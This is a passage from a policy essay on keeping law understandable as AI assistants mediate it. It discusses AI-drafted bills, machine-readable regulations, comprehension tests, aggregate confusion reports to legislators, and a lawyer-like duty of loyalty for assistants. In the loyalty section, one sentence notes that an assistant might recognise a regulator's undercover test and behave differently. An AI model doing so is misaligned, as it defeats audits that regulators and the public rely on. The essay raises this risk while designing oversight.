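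AI could do much of that rewriting, and would be more useful to legislators than to readers. A chatbot's plain version helps only the person who asked for it. If a legislature uses AI to rewrite a bill and its lawyers check the result before the vote, the clear version becomes the law for everyone if the bill passes. But clear wording won't help someone who has to prove they worked 80 hours and has no payslip.

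### When clearer law is longer

In *Superficial Proxies for Simplicity in Tax Law* (2019), DePaul University law professor Cauble argues that real simplification often takes more law, though politicians often equate simplifying the law with shortening it. Cauble measures simplicity by what it costs people to plan, file and deal with the tax authority.

A legislature can save words by referring to another section instead of repeating it. In the tenant example, it could write, "Section 12 applies to lodgers, but with 14 days in place of 28 and without subsection (3)." A lodger would then have to find section 12 and make those changes in their head. Writing out the lodger's rule in full would make the law longer but spare every lodger that work. It would also let a later legislature change the tenant's rule without accidentally changing the lodger's.

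Cauble describes other ways brevity can backfire. A short tax rule may produce results that don't match what people actually gained or lost, misleading anyone who relies on common sense. The IRS may shorten a guide by leaving out exceptions. Officials may say nothing about a difficult point, leaving taxpayers to guess. If an agency repeals a regulation that explained a tax law, people still have to obey the law, but without the explanation.

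Talk of simplicity can also hide a different aim. Finding the right bracket was never the hard part of a tax return, yet politicians often present having fewer brackets as a simplification. Cauble thinks the real purpose is often to make the tax system less progressive, so that rates rise less as income does.

Cauble acknowledges there is no proof that political speeches about long laws cause bad drafting. Still, the argument is a good reason not to judge AI tools for repeal, or any other reform, by how many words they remove. Blank and Osofsky suggest a more useful test, in which an outside reviewer, such as the taxpayer watchdog, compares the IRS's simple guides with the law itself. If the IRS had to leave something out to make a rule sound simple, that would be a clue to Congress that the rule was too complicated.

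### Rules that programs can read

Agencies could also publish structured versions of their most important regulations, as *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The ordinary text would remain the law. The structured version, published next to it, would list who has to do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, in a format any program could process. Where a rule was precise enough, agencies could turn it into code that produced a decision.

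Some legal rules have already been written in a form that computers can apply. In 1986, computer scientists published parts of the British Nationality Act as logical rules. More recently, the company Symbium has encoded some of California's building permit rules to speed up approvals for home solar panels.

Programs would be the main users of rules written as logical steps, but people could benefit indirectly. Turning a rule into logical steps can expose mistakes that drafters miss. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a Utah law that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. A tax code written this way would also help the few people who study the law closely. A reporter could run 10,000 invented families through it to find incomes at which a raise leaves a family worse off.

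Chaudhri and colleagues don't report any test of whether people understand a regulation better when it has a machine-readable version. Blank and Osofsky consider a similar idea, having Congress draft tax law in more formal, logical language, and concede that average taxpayers might find it no easier to understand. They respond that the IRS could offer free tools to apply the law. Such tools would help people file, as Direct File did, but people would understand their taxes no better than they do with TurboTax.

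Machine-readable rules could add to the original worry. They would make AI assistants more reliable, so people would have even less reason to complain about the written version. Chaudhri and colleagues warn that using such tools blindly "may entrench inefficiencies."

The two versions could also disagree. When Han and colleagues checked AI-written tax code against a reference version, one of the mistakes they found was in the reference. If thousands of assistants relied on official code with an error like that, the error would in practice apply to people, whatever the legal text said. thirdorder, who has written with Chaudhri on the subject, adds in *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn’t write the rules* that computer analysis alone can't make a decision legitimate. People still have to decide what the rules should be, which is hard if only the programs' version is readable.

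### Could people predict the result?

A more direct safeguard would be to test whether ordinary people, without help from AI, can work out what a rule would do. The results would measure how well the rule meets Zelenak's pencil-and-paper standard. None of the proposals above requires a law to pass such a test before it is enacted, so they provide no evidence of how well this would work.

Before a new benefit rule took effect, an independent office could recruit a few hundred of the people the rule would cover, have them read it, and ask them to judge some invented cases. If the rule required 80 hours of work or volunteering a month, the office might ask whether a woman who works 50 hours in a shop and volunteers for 25 qualifies. She doesn't, because she is five hours short. For a tax rule, the office might ask how much of a $1,000 raise a family would keep.

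The office would have to allow for guessing. If 60% of people answered a yes-or-no question correctly, but everyone who didn't understand the rule guessed and half of them guessed right, then only 20% had understood it. The office would also need to test the right people. Kaplow's detailed rules about trucks carrying explosives only need to make sense to the people who drive those trucks.

Keeping test-takers from using AI would be a practical problem. Martinez and colleagues made their online volunteers promise not to use a language model, and excluded anyone they decided had used one. A government test would probably have to take place in a supervised room.

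*The Journey to Comprehensibility*, a study of court forms, found only a limited number of earlier studies that tested how well people understand such forms. Those studies generally called for substantial changes to the language, and one line of research concluded that people shouldn't use the forms without legal support. A required comprehension test would at least reveal such problems before millions of people received a form.

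But a legislature could ignore a bad score as easily as Congress ignored the warning about the minimum tax. The test would be more effective if failing it had consequences. For example, a failing score might bar an agency from penalizing honest mistakes under a rule until most people can predict the rule's results. Legislators might never agree to that, since it would limit their own laws.

Drafters might also pass the test by making a rule simpler but worse. "Everyone pays $500" would get a nearly perfect score, but it would be a terrible tax. Drafters could also raise a benefit rule's score by removing an exception for people who are ill. The results would therefore need to appear with an account of who gained and lost from each simplification.

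### Letting assistants report confusion

AI companies could replace some of the lost complaints by telling lawmakers where people get stuck. The 1998 law already calls for something similar, an annual IRS report on taxpayers' common questions and mistakes and on the areas where the agency's own officers misapply the law. But the IRS never hears the questions people take to a chatbot. Blank and Osofsky want to revive the report, though they don't suggest adding data from AI assistants, and that idea hasn't been tried.

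A useful report would count the problems people have with each rule. To use invented numbers, it might show that 60,000 people asked about the overtime deduction in March, and that 24,000 of them couldn't tell which figure on their pay stub to use. Angry letters about taxes are rarely that specific. Congress could then require employers to print the right figure. The IRS got similar clues about reporting deadlines from running Direct File.

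The risk is to privacy. To find out whether they qualify for a benefit, people may tell an assistant about an illness, some cash wages or a partner who has moved in. If those conversations reached the state, it would learn things some people are afraid to tell it, and others would stop asking for help. Chaudhri and colleagues similarly warn that software for checking whether people are following rules could create new forms of surveillance.

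They recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. This could prove that a person's income is below a limit, but it couldn't show what confused thousands of users. For that, a company would have to combine the conversations itself, send only totals, and leave out any group small enough for its members to be identified. The reports should go to the legislature instead of the office that investigates fraud. These protections remove detail, so lawmakers might learn that a rule confuses people without learning why.

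The reports would have gaps even if privacy were no problem. People without AI wouldn't appear in them, though they have the most trouble with a confusing rule. When an assistant completes a form on its own, there is no user confusion to record, so the assistant would have to report its own difficulties, such as a rule it could read in two ways. A company that sells tax help might also prefer not to draw attention to the rules that bring in its customers.

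A monthly report would work only if lawmakers cared about the numbers in it. The IRS asked users of its chatbot whether the answers had helped, but never looked at the replies. Lawmakers have more reason to respond to angry voters, who can vote against them. Publishing the figures would help, because journalists and opposition candidates could use them.

### Whose side is the assistant on?

Lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, so they must put their clients' interests first and disclose any conflict of interest. Legislators could impose a similar duty on companies whose AI assistants deal with the state on people's behalf. The rules for lawyers are a useful model, but they aren't evidence that the duty would work for AI.

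In practice, the duty would mostly concern what an assistant has to mention. An assistant partnered with a tax company would have to tell people who qualify for Free File about it before recommending the company's app. An assistant that received a person's benefits refusal would have to mention the right to appeal and the deadline. One that filed a tax return would have to point out anything likely to affect the person's decisions, such as a credit that shrinks if they get a raise. Most people might skip these explanations, but anyone who wanted to understand a rule would have somewhere to start.

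A regulator could check this by posing as, say, 1,000 ordinary taxpayers who all qualify for free filing and counting how many are told about it. This would catch a company that regularly steered people to a partner. It would be less effective against an assistant that recognized the test, a risk Kolt warns about.

The duty of loyalty would be hardest to apply to an assistant that the government provides. A benefits agency saves money when people don't claim, so being loyal to applicants would cost it money. People would be safer if they could also get advice from an assistant that the agency didn't run or pay for.

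An assistant's loyalty to its user also doesn't make rules clearer. A perfectly loyal assistant would find every exemption its user could claim but leave the rule just as confusing for the next person. Similarly, São Paulo's Poupatempo centers made it easier to renew a license without changing the requirements. If assistants found so many exemptions that an agency lost money, the agency might add conditions to close them, much as Hoffman expects insurers to respond to customers with AI.

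Loyalty could also conflict with reporting confusion to lawmakers. A loyal assistant shouldn't pass on anything about a user's problems without permission, even as part of a count of many users. People who fear the benefits office would be the most likely to refuse, so the reports could miss the rules that frighten people most. An assistant could instead offer to help the user write to their representative about a confusing rule, and let the user decide what to reveal.
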